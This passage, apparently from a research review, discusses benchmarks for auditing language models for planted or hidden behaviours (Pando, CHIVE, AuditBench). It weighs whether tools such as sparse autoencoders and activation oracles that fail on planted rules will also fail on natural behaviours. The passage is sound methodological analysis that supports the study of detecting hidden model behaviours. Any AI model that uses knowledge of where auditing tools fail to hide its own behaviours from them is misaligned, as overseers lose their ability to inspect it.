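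Failures on Pando may carry over to real problems better than successes do. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that can't recover a simple planted rule is unlikely to solve a harder real problem. This is reasonable for a general-purpose tool, but a tool could fail on Pando for reasons specific to the benchmark. For instance, the sparse autoencoders were made for Gemma 2 before the researchers planted any rules, so they may have lacked suitable features.

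CHIVE differs from AuditBench in its task and available evidence as well as in its use of natural behaviours, so its result does not prove that natural behaviours caused the difference. Researchers could separate these factors by using CHIVE's questions on AuditBench's models. If activation oracles helped predict the effects of edits on planted behaviours, their failure on natural ones would probably be due to the kind of behaviour. If the oracles still didn't help, the more likely explanation would be that they can reveal an unusual topic but not what makes a model act on it.
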